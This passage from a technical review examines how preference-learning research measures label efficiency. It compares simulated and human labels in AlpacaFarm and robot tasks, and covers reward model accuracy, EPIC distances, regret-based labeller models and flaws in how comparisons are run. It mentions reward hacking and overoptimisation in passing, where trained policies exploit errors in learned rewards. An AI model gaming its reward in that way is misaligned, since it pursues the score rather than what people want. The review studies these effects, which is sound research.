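Metcalf and colleagues conclude that findings from simulated labels probably carry over to people until the final round of feedback. Their evidence is indirect. They used one learning method throughout, so they could not check whether two methods would rank in the same order with human labels as with simulated ones.

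### *AlpacaFarm* and the ranking of methods

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared rankings and tested label agreement and results after training. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 demonstrations of how to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions.

Crowdworkers labelled these pairs for 30 cents each, or $3,000 in total. Dubois and colleagues had selected the 16 workers out of 34 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

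The simulated labeller cost $6 per 1,000 labels. Its 13 simulated annotators used different language models, prompts and examples to imitate the differences between people. The program reversed 25% of their choices at random to imitate each person's inconsistency. Dubois and colleagues judged finished policies with the same 13 annotators, but without the reversals.

Before any reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time. Another person agreed with such a vote 66% of the time, so by this measure the simulator was about as good a substitute for a person as a different person would be.

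To compare rankings, Dubois and colleagues trained several methods on simulated labels and judged them with the simulator, then trained the same methods on human labels and had people judge them. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Policy | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
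| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on responses chosen by best-of-N sampling, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred response in each pair without using a reward model.

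The rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. This includes models such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which Dubois and colleagues had not trained, so for those models only the judge changed between the simulated and human results. Without them, the correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to one neighbouring pair being swapped among the six policies in the table.

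The evidence is weaker than these correlations suggest, because two of the six policies learned only from demonstrations and only four used preference labels. Those four ranked in the same order with human and simulated labels, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

Simulation also influenced which methods were tested with people. Dubois and colleagues left out two methods that had done poorly with simulated labels, so the comparison could not show whether the simulator had undervalued either one. There is also no human result for direct preference optimisation, which tied with PPO in simulation.

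The rankings may have matched partly because both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer responses. The average length rose from 278 characters before preference training to 570 with best-of-16 sampling, and PPO's responses were longer still. One of the two disagreements in the full ranking involved ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. The crowdworkers ranked it just below PPO, while the simulated annotators ranked it well above PPO.

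All the methods used the same 10,000 pairs, because Dubois and colleagues wanted to hold the cost of labelling constant. Their results support using simulated labels to compare training algorithms, but do not show that simulated labels correctly rank different ways of choosing pairs or different numbers of labels. The human win rates of the four methods also spanned 17 percentage points, whereas differences between label-saving methods can be much smaller, as SE-POPO's results showed.

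### A cleaner labeller can mislead

Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator, a single GPT-4 prompt with no added noise. Its choices matched the human majority 65% of the time, and one of their other GPT-4 prompts reached 68%. The noisy simulator matched people less often, since reversing a quarter of its labels lowers agreement from 65% to about 58%. A researcher who considered only label agreement would choose the single prompt.

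With human labels, win rates rose as the policies optimised harder against the reward model, then fell because of overoptimisation. The noisy simulator reproduced this rise and fall. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, which would have encouraged researchers to train for much too long. The single prompt also made best-of-1,024 sampling appear much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO.

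Dubois and colleagues think variation between labels is part of the reason. A new label differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulator and 10% for the single prompt. Noisy labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. Randomly reversing labels seemed to produce some overoptimisation by itself, and combining this with all 13 annotators produced the strongest effect.

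The noisy simulator was the better research tool, but it trained a worse chatbot. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge PPO policies trained on each kind of label:

| Source of labels | Agreement with people | Variation between labels | Overoptimisation appeared | Human win rate of the PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| 13 annotators, 25% reversed | About 58% | 43% | Yes | 43% |
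| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 10% | No | 50% |

Before this training, the policy's win rate was 44%, so the noisy simulator's labels produced no improvement that people could see. The simulator's own judges measured a gain of about 10 points from PPO.

Labels can be a poor guide to what people want if the labeller's preferences differ from theirs or if individual labels vary at random. The human labels were noisy, but they came from the same kind of people who judged the results. GPT-4's labels had little noise but reflected somewhat different preferences. The noisy simulator's labels had both problems and varied even more than the human labels. These differences would explain the order of the three win rates.

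On close pairs, the reversals alone reduced the 10,000 labels to the equivalent of about 2,500 clean ones. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy simulator for comparing methods, because methods meant for human labels must work despite such noise. For training a model that people will use, they recommend a single consistent labeller, since there is no reason to add noise.

Their tests covered simple, single-turn instructions and one starting model, which is very small by today's standards. They also assumed access to a labeller much more capable than the policy. Asghari and colleagues rely on the same condition in more recent work, arguing that their results are more likely to carry over to people because their simulator's choices are far more complex than the policies it labels. This argument is reasonable, but they trained and tested only on simulated choices. Developers of the most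 capable models would have no stronger model to use as the labeller.

### Recent results on robot tasks

Luu and colleagues compared human and oracle labels for VOTP, their method for extending ten labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. The human labels for locomotion came from an earlier project, and four people with no background in robotics labelled the manipulation tasks. For reference, the table also includes the paper's results for a policy trained with every reward set to zero and one trained on the true reward. The first three rows show a normalised score, and the others show a success rate in per cent.

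| Task | Zero reward | Human labels | Oracle labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 109.3 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 59.4 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 90.8 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 55.9 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
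| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 46.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 65.6 |

The average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with oracle labels. The two walker datasets account for the whole difference. On the other five tasks, scores were very slightly higher on average with human labels. Two tasks have the same oracle score of 57.6, but the paper's main results give the same average for both, so this is not a copying error. The human-label comparison also gives both tasks a spread of 5.4, which does seem to be a copying error, because the main results give 7.4 for sweeping.

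The zero-reward column shows that some of these tasks are a weak test of the labels. The policies learned from fixed recordings, and imitating the recorded behaviour is enough for considerable success. On the sweeping task, training with the true reward scored only 19 points higher than training with a useless one, so human and oracle labels could differ considerably in quality and still produce similar scores. On the walker medium-expert dataset, the policy trained on human labels scored lower than the one trained with no reward information. Luu and colleagues describe the drop on the walker tasks as slight, but on this dataset it was 17 points.

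The comparison leaves out the hopper medium-replay dataset, on which human labels clearly worked better than oracle labels. Oracle labels did not work well there for any of the existing methods, even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues therefore used human labels for that dataset in their main experiments, where VOTP did slightly better than the true reward. Including the dataset in the comparison would probably have narrowed or reversed the difference in the averages.

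Larger collections of human labels also give good results on tasks of this kind. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, gathered crowdsourced feedback for 30 datasets and filtered it twice to remove unreliable answers. Policies trained on this feedback were competitive with those trained on carefully designed reward functions. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment with small batches of expert labels, in which human and synthetic labels often disagreed. As in the first round of the walking-robot study, frequent disagreement over individual pairs need not prevent a policy from learning the task.

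### Do rankings carry over to people?

Few robotics projects have compared methods under both human and oracle labels. Cao and colleagues ran a small human test of their residual method, which adds a learned correction to a rough reward. Five volunteers provided 400 labels per run to teach a simulated arm to open a window. The residual method learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate, as it had with oracle labels on other tasks. Cao and colleagues did not report an oracle experiment on the window task, so the comparison between human and oracle labels is indirect.

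The volunteers' choices also depended partly on the true reward. The interface showed each clip's total reward, and the researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and to use the totals when they were unsure. For close pairs, some volunteers may have just picked the clip with the higher total, as an oracle would.

Even so, people sometimes chose against the reward shown on the screen. Cao and colleagues give an example and report that most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward in comparisons like it. A movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect to someone watching. The researchers do not report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much the volunteers' labels differed from an oracle's overall.

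*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tests R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, R4 takes one recording from each rating class and adjusts the reward model to rank them in the order of their ratings. With simulated ratings, R4 matched or beat existing methods on robot tasks. With ratings from people on two tasks, it again beat an earlier rating-based method, although results varied substantially between participants.

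In both projects, the researchers' own method won with people as well as with simulated feedback. That is encouraging, but each human test compared only two methods. In Zhou and Biyik's experiment, however, the benefit of active selection disappeared when they switched to crowdworkers' labels. Of these tests, theirs is the most relevant to label-efficiency research, because it changed only which pairs received labels.

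## Measuring label efficiency

Whether a method saves labels depends on what researchers count as a good result. They can test the reward model by itself, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as one benefit of training it separately, or they can train a policy on it and test the policy. Testing only the reward model takes less compute, but the results often predict the policy's performance poorly.

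### Accuracy on held-out labels

The most common test is to hold out some labels and count how often the reward model scores the preferred option higher. This test needs no ground-truth reward, so it works with human labels.

Errors in the test labels make the differences between reward models' scores smaller. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model that ranks a share q of the pairs correctly will match 0.2 + 0.6q of the labels. A model that gets 90% of pairs right then scores 74%, and one that gets 95% right scores 77%, only three points more, although it makes half as many errors. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76% on labels from *HelpSteer3*, and these accuracies had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on the reward models. A score that also took the reward models' stated reasons into account predicted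 policy quality better.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. The robot reward model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7, but did worse on larger differences. Labels gathered by active selection therefore make a poor test set, and researchers should test on a separate random sample.

A reward model can do well on an easy test and still provide a poor reward. In *Event2Reward* (2026), part of a robot reward model learned to tell successful recordings from failed ones, and was right 98.3% of the time on four tasks. Policies trained with this version of the model had a mean evaluation AUC (area under the curve) of 19.4%, compared with 36.7% for a version trained to judge progress relations. Training the policy required a useful reward at each moment, which a comparison of two whole recordings does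 not directly provide.

### Does accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

Accuracy is fairly informative when the reward model only has to choose among finished responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark that mostly requires picking the one correct response out of four, then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses on standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), three ways of training a reward model also ranked in the same order on pairwise accuracy as on choosing the best of four responses.

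Benchmark scores predict policy quality less well when the policy is trained with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO, and the scores were informative only at the low end. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built on language models of a different lineage from the policy.

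Other recent results are consistent with this. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly led to overoptimisation under PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between three benchmarks and PPO results. The sample was probably only six reward models, because rankings of six can produce all the reported values. With a sample that small, chance alone could easily give correlations of this size.

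*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) offers one explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose three likely responses have true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. It ranks them perfectly, but each update barely raises the probability of the best response. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses, raised to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

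They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the ground truth. They first put all the rewards on the same scale, so that multiplying every score by a constant would make no difference.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
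| Learned from an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the gaps narrowed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policy learned much more slowly from the narrowed version of the true reward than from less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across all the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The negative correlation depends partly on the narrowed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to make their point. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when the gains from inaccurate reward models level off sooner and these models can lead to overoptimisation.

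In the first row of the table, the reward model trained only on the policy's own responses was the most accurate on those responses and the least accurate on the public dataset. A researcher who tested online collection only on the public dataset would wrongly conclude that online labels were less useful.

Some ranking errors can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response, training on the true reward first makes that response dominant, and progress then stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best response.

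Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models on 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors when all the worse responses scored below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to favour those responses. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

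Many claims about label efficiency are based on the reward model's accuracy or a similar measure. BAL-PM, for example, needed a third fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well, but nobody has shown that it would also need a third fewer to train an equally good policy.

### Distance between reward functions

Researchers who have the ground-truth reward can compare the learned reward with it directly, but subtracting one from the other does not work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. For example, a robot might earn a bonus for each step towards a door and lose it on the way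 back. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both kinds of change. The first step removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar m\right)$$

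Here a is the action, m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and ending up in a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over randomly drawn states. The second step calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.1 for a correlation of 0.98 and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze, using transitions from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two. In the last column, higher returns are better.

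| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to fool the distance measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives more reward than at the real one. The random agent and the expert rarely go there, so the distance measured on their data is tiny, but a policy trained on this reward fails. The problem showed up only when the distance was measured on data from the mixture. Overoptimisation is hard to detect for the same reason, since training can take the policy to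 behaviour that the test never covered.

EPIC comes with a guarantee. The true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, is larger when the test covers less of what the best policies do. The guarantee is loose. Once the distance passes 1/16, or about 0.06, the permitted loss exceeds the return from earning a typical reward at every step.

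EPIC also averages over transitions that may be physically impossible, where a learned reward can take any value. In a robot-arm task in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than one learned from reward values, although the policy trained on the preference-based reward did worse. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which uses the environment's actual transitions.

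Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further by defining a family of distances for which a small value is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, a STARC distance had a 0.86 correlation with the loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimating the distance was harder in a continuous environment. The distance between a reward and its shaped copy should be zero, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reward's exact opposite. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such estimates can still rank rewards correctly.

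A chatbot reward that scores only complete responses has no shaping between states to remove. The closest equivalent is the correlation between its scores and a gold model's after subtracting each prompt's average. This correlation depends just as heavily on which responses the researcher includes.

### Return and win rate

Testing the trained policy avoids these problems, but the result also depends on the training algorithm. A good reward model can look bad because the algorithm failed to optimise it. The test can also miss errors in the reward model. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward model ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unavailable, it will choose C, the worst outcome for the user.

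In control tasks, researchers usually divide the policy's return by that of a policy trained on the true reward. This ratio can overstate the labels' contribution, because a policy trained with no reward information may already score well above zero. In the puck-sweeping task that Luu and colleagues used, the policy scored 57.6 with oracle labels and 65.6 with the true reward, a ratio of 88%. But a policy trained with no reward information scored 46.6, so the labels supplied only 58% of the available improvement. A policy trained on preferences can also outperform one trained on the true reward. In an altered version of the maze above, the first earned −5.0 and the second −6.6.

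Win rates have no natural zero or maximum either, since they depend on the opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to a gain in reward of 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 95% corresponds to 0.75. Win rates also depend on the judge. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training on a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised scores on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark, mainly by making answers longer. An average can hide other faults too. Oh and colleagues found that some win rates rose while general ability fell. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robot policies whose task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. Researchers watching only for a fall in overall success would have missed that failure.

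### A better result or fewer labels

Researchers can measure label efficiency by fixing the number of labels and comparing performance, or by fixing a performance level and comparing how many labels each method needs to reach it. When the learning curve is flat, a small difference in performance can correspond to a large difference in the number of labels needed.

Suppose a standard method reaches a win rate of 70% with 20,000 labels, and its shortfall from 100% shrinks in proportion to n^(−b), where n is the number of labels. A new method reaches 73% with the same 20,000 labels. The standard method would need (0.30/0.27)^(1/b) times as many labels to reach 73%.

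| Exponent b | Standard method with 200,000 labels | Labels it needs to reach 73% | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85.0% | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| 0.10 | 76.2% | 57,000 | 2.9 times |
| 0.05 | 73.3% | 165,000 | 8.2 times |

The gain is three points in every row. It becomes a large saving in the last row because extra labels improve the standard method so little there. A buyer who needs 73% would save most of the cost, but one who would accept 70% would benefit much less.

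When the curve is flat, a small error in the measured win rate also becomes a large error in the estimated saving. With 1,000 test prompts, each counted as a win or a loss, the 95% range around a 73% win rate is about ±2.8 points. In the last row, that range corresponds to a saving of between 1.1 and 70 times, even if the standard method's curve is known exactly. Testing both methods on the same prompts would narrow the range. Researchers should report the difference in win rate alongside any saving in labels, and preferably both full curves, since one method can be ahead with few labels and behind with many. Asghari and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scale for the number of labels, which makes differences between the curves easier to see.

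### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues matched 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000 online ones, and projected that 1 million online labels would match 1 billion offline. To make the projection, they fitted this formula to each method's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ between the methods. The win rates are equal when (n/a)^b is the same for both, so the logarithm of the number of offline labels needed to match the online method is linear in the logarithm of the number of online labels. The slope is the online value of b divided by the offline value.

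The two published comparisons are enough to work out this slope. Going from 20,000 to 1 million online labels is a 50-fold increase. The matching offline labels go from 200,000 to 1 billion, a 5,000-fold increase. The ratio of the exponents must therefore be

$$\frac{\ln 5000}{\ln 50} \approx 2.2$$

The projected saving is very sensitive to this ratio. At 1 million labels it equals 10 × 50^(ratio − 1), so a ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230 times and a ratio of 2.5 about 3,500 times. If the exponents were equal, the saving would stay at ten times. Asghari and colleagues give no margin of error for the exponents.

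The projection also goes far beyond the data. One billion labels is 5,000 times the number used in the largest offline experiment. One million is at least five times the number any online run could have used, because the training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each.

The formula assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. Offline labels compare only responses from the starting policy, so offline training may well level off below that. If it levelled off below the online method's win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match the online method, and the saving would have no finite value. The online curve could also flatten earlier than the formula predicts. Unlike the measured tenfold saving, the thousandfold saving depends mostly on the choice of formula.

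### Hidden uses of the ground truth

Synthetic feedback lets a developer check a policy against the ground truth for free, but a developer who relies on people would have to pay for each check. Any decision based on the ground truth therefore uses uncounted labels.

Tuning is the most common case. Asghari and colleagues developed their methods by trial and error, and set aside 1,000 prompts for testing and choosing settings. With human judges, comparing 20 settings on those prompts would take 20,000 judgements, the same number the online method needed for its tenfold reduction in labels. Some settings, such as SURF's confidence threshold, also differ between tasks, so someone with a new task and few labels would have to collect many more to choose a value.

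Choosing when to stop training also uses the ground truth. The offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues was the best of about 20 saved versions, each scored on 1,000 prompts. That again takes about 20,000 judgements, which this time benefit the baseline. Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each PPO policy across several settings, which may partly explain why so many reward models seemed equally good. This rule gives full credit to a reward model that produces a good policy, even if further training against it then ruins that policy. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by choosing it with held-out labels that they count towards the label budget.

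The third hidden use is letting one simulator both supply the labels and judge the policies. A method can then score best by exploiting the simulator's quirks. *EnGRICH* (2026) judged the finished policies with evaluators independent of the reward models used in training. Reporting results from both the original simulator and a separate judge would show how much of a gain depends on those quirks.

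### What a fair comparison needs

A method's label count should include the randomly chosen labels that start the process and any labels used for earlier tasks. The random baseline should get the same policy training and as much tuning as the new method. Otherwise, the effect of a better learning rate can be mistaken for the effect of a better selection rule.

Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 16 × (s/d)² runs per method, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference. If win rates have a standard deviation of three points, detecting a five-point difference takes about six runs per method, and detecting a two-point difference takes 36. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues averaged three runs, and Asghari and colleagues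 do not mention repeating theirs. Three runs are enough to detect large differences, but many reported differences between selection rules are only a few points.

The comparison should also include the time spent on selection. Oh and colleagues measured nearly three extra minutes per cycle, which would add up to about seven and a half hours over 10,000 labels in batches of 64. If 64 annotators were working online and each needed a minute per label, they would wait nearly three minutes for every minute of work, unless the software prepared the next batch while they were labelling.

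## What synthetic feedback can and cannot evaluate

Even a fair comparison, with enough runs and a well-tuned baseline, depends on the simulated labeller. It shows how many labels a method needs to recover a given reward when a given rule generates the labels from that reward. More simulated runs cannot show whether human labels arise in the same way.

The condition includes every detail of how the labeller chooses, and it is easy to misstate. For example, Metz and colleagues describe the 2017 oracle as switching 10% of its labels, but the 10% was only an assumption in the learner's reward model.

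### What a conditional result supports

Simulation works well for comparing learning algorithms. If two algorithms get their labels from the same program, a difference between them that holds up over many runs must come from the algorithms. Researchers can also change one part of a method and keep the rest fixed, as Lee and colleagues did when they added PEBBLE's two ideas one at a time. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by plotting the true reward throughout training, which is possible only when the target is known.

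Simulation can also test whether a method copes with a specified error. When Cao and colleagues drew labels for a button-pressing task at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, PEBBLE succeeded 72% of the time and their residual method with a hand-written prior succeeded 98.5%. This shows that the residual method tolerates that kind of error, but not how often people make it.

Cao and colleagues also tested their trained policies on a real robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the residual method succeeded in 95% of attempts after 800,000 steps of simulated training, and PEBBLE never succeeded. The test shows that policies trained in simulation can work on a physical robot. Because a formula supplied all the training labels, it doesn't show whether the method would work with human labels.

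### Do people add up the rewards?

Most simulated labellers for control tasks score a clip by adding up the rewards in it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people pay more attention to whether the agent made good decisions.

Their example is an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps in the wrong direction. Both clips return −2, so a labeller that adds up rewards rates them equally, but most people would probably choose the first.

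Knox and colleagues propose that people compare clips by regret, the reward that the agent's decisions gave up. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from state s. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where V* is −5. The good clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad clip moves directly away and ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is 4. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the good clip a 98% chance of being preferred if it compares the clips by regret, where lower is better, but only 50% if it compares them by summed reward, which is −2 for both.

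When results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best one available at the time. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The researchers tested both rules on a game in which a van drives across a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount. They taught players these values as amounts of money, then asked them to compare short clips. After removing players who seemed inattentive or confused, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

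The regret rule predicted these labels with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person gave. Regret fits better, but neither rule fits closely, partly because some people answered "same" and the loss on those pairs cannot be below 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the clip that ended with better prospects, which is more direct evidence that summed reward leaves something out.

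The choice of rule affected how many labels the learner needed. With about 20 to 90 labels, learning under the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than learning under summed reward. With 180 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help learning under summed reward. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than random driving.

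Regret could also explain why human labels beat the game score on Enduro in 2017. A car closing in on another has better prospects than one far behind, even if neither has scored yet.

Some researchers now avoid summed reward when they simulate labels. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) trains agents on preferences instead of rewards. For feedback on single steps, its simulated labeller compares actions by how much each falls short of the best one, which amounts to comparing their regret. Calculating regret took too much computation for the tasks in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), so its simulated labeller compares whole runs instead of clips. Summed reward and regret rank complete runs from the same starting point the same way if chance does not affect the outcomes. However, a label on a whole run gives less information about which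 moments were good.

The regret rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it. The choice between the two rules makes little difference for chatbots, where people usually compare complete responses. It could matter more as people start to judge parts of long tasks that AI agents carry out.

### When the learner assumes the right rule

Many experiments draw synthetic labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, then fit the reward model under the assumption that people choose according to the same formula. That assumption is correct for the synthetic labels, so the learner only has to estimate the rewards. This makes the problem unusually easy, because every remaining error comes from having too few labels or too small a network.

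If people follow another rule, there is a second source of error, which does not shrink as labels accumulate. A simple way to write the total is

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n} + b^2}$$

Here n is the number of labels, c depends on how noisy they are, and b is the error from assuming the wrong rule. The table uses c = 10 and, for the wrong rule, b = 0.1.

| Labels | Error with the right rule | Error with the wrong rule |
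|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A method that makes 1,000 labels as useful as 4,000 halves the error in the middle column but lowers it by only about a fifth in the last column. A real gain in label efficiency, measured in simulation, can therefore help a developer much less than expected.

In one experiment, Knox and colleagues created 100 delivery maps, generated labels with each rule, and deliberately gave each learner the rule that had generated its labels. Regret gave better results at every number of labels. As they note, this tests how informative labels would be if people followed each rule exactly.

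Even a learner that knows the rule cannot always recover the reward. In another of their examples, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. With either prize, an oracle that compares outcomes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing. Its labels are the same in both games, so the agent cannot learn from any number of them whether to gamble.

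Labels with Bradley–Terry noise would eventually reveal the difference, but few developers could collect enough of them. The labeller would choose the safe option over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons for a prize of 11 and once in 8,100 for a prize of 9.

A researcher can make the test harder without collecting human labels by generating synthetic labels with one rule and training the learner as if they followed another. *B-Pref* already does this to some extent by simulating labellers who are short-sighted or make mistakes. A method that keeps its advantage under several mismatched rules is a better candidate for use with people, though the researcher still has to guess which mismatches matter.

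### How the question is put

Labels from people also depend on the interface. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used the delivery game to test whether they could make people's choices follow summed reward or regret more closely. Every group within an experiment learned the same reward values, so any difference between groups came from how people turned those values into choices.

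| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate one of them | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught this in one game and collected labels in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved answers slightly towards summed reward. In a version of the game that involved luck, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant this to make people count good luck in a clip's favour, but the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

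Teaching people to follow the learner's formula did not always produce a better reward model. When people learned to add up rewards, their labels fit the formula better, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that summed-reward labels leave out, as in the gambling example.

These results make one human test of the residual method look less independent of simulation. Cao and colleagues' volunteers could see each clip's total reward, and in the delivery game, showing people the totals brought their choices closer to those totals, even without an instruction to use them.

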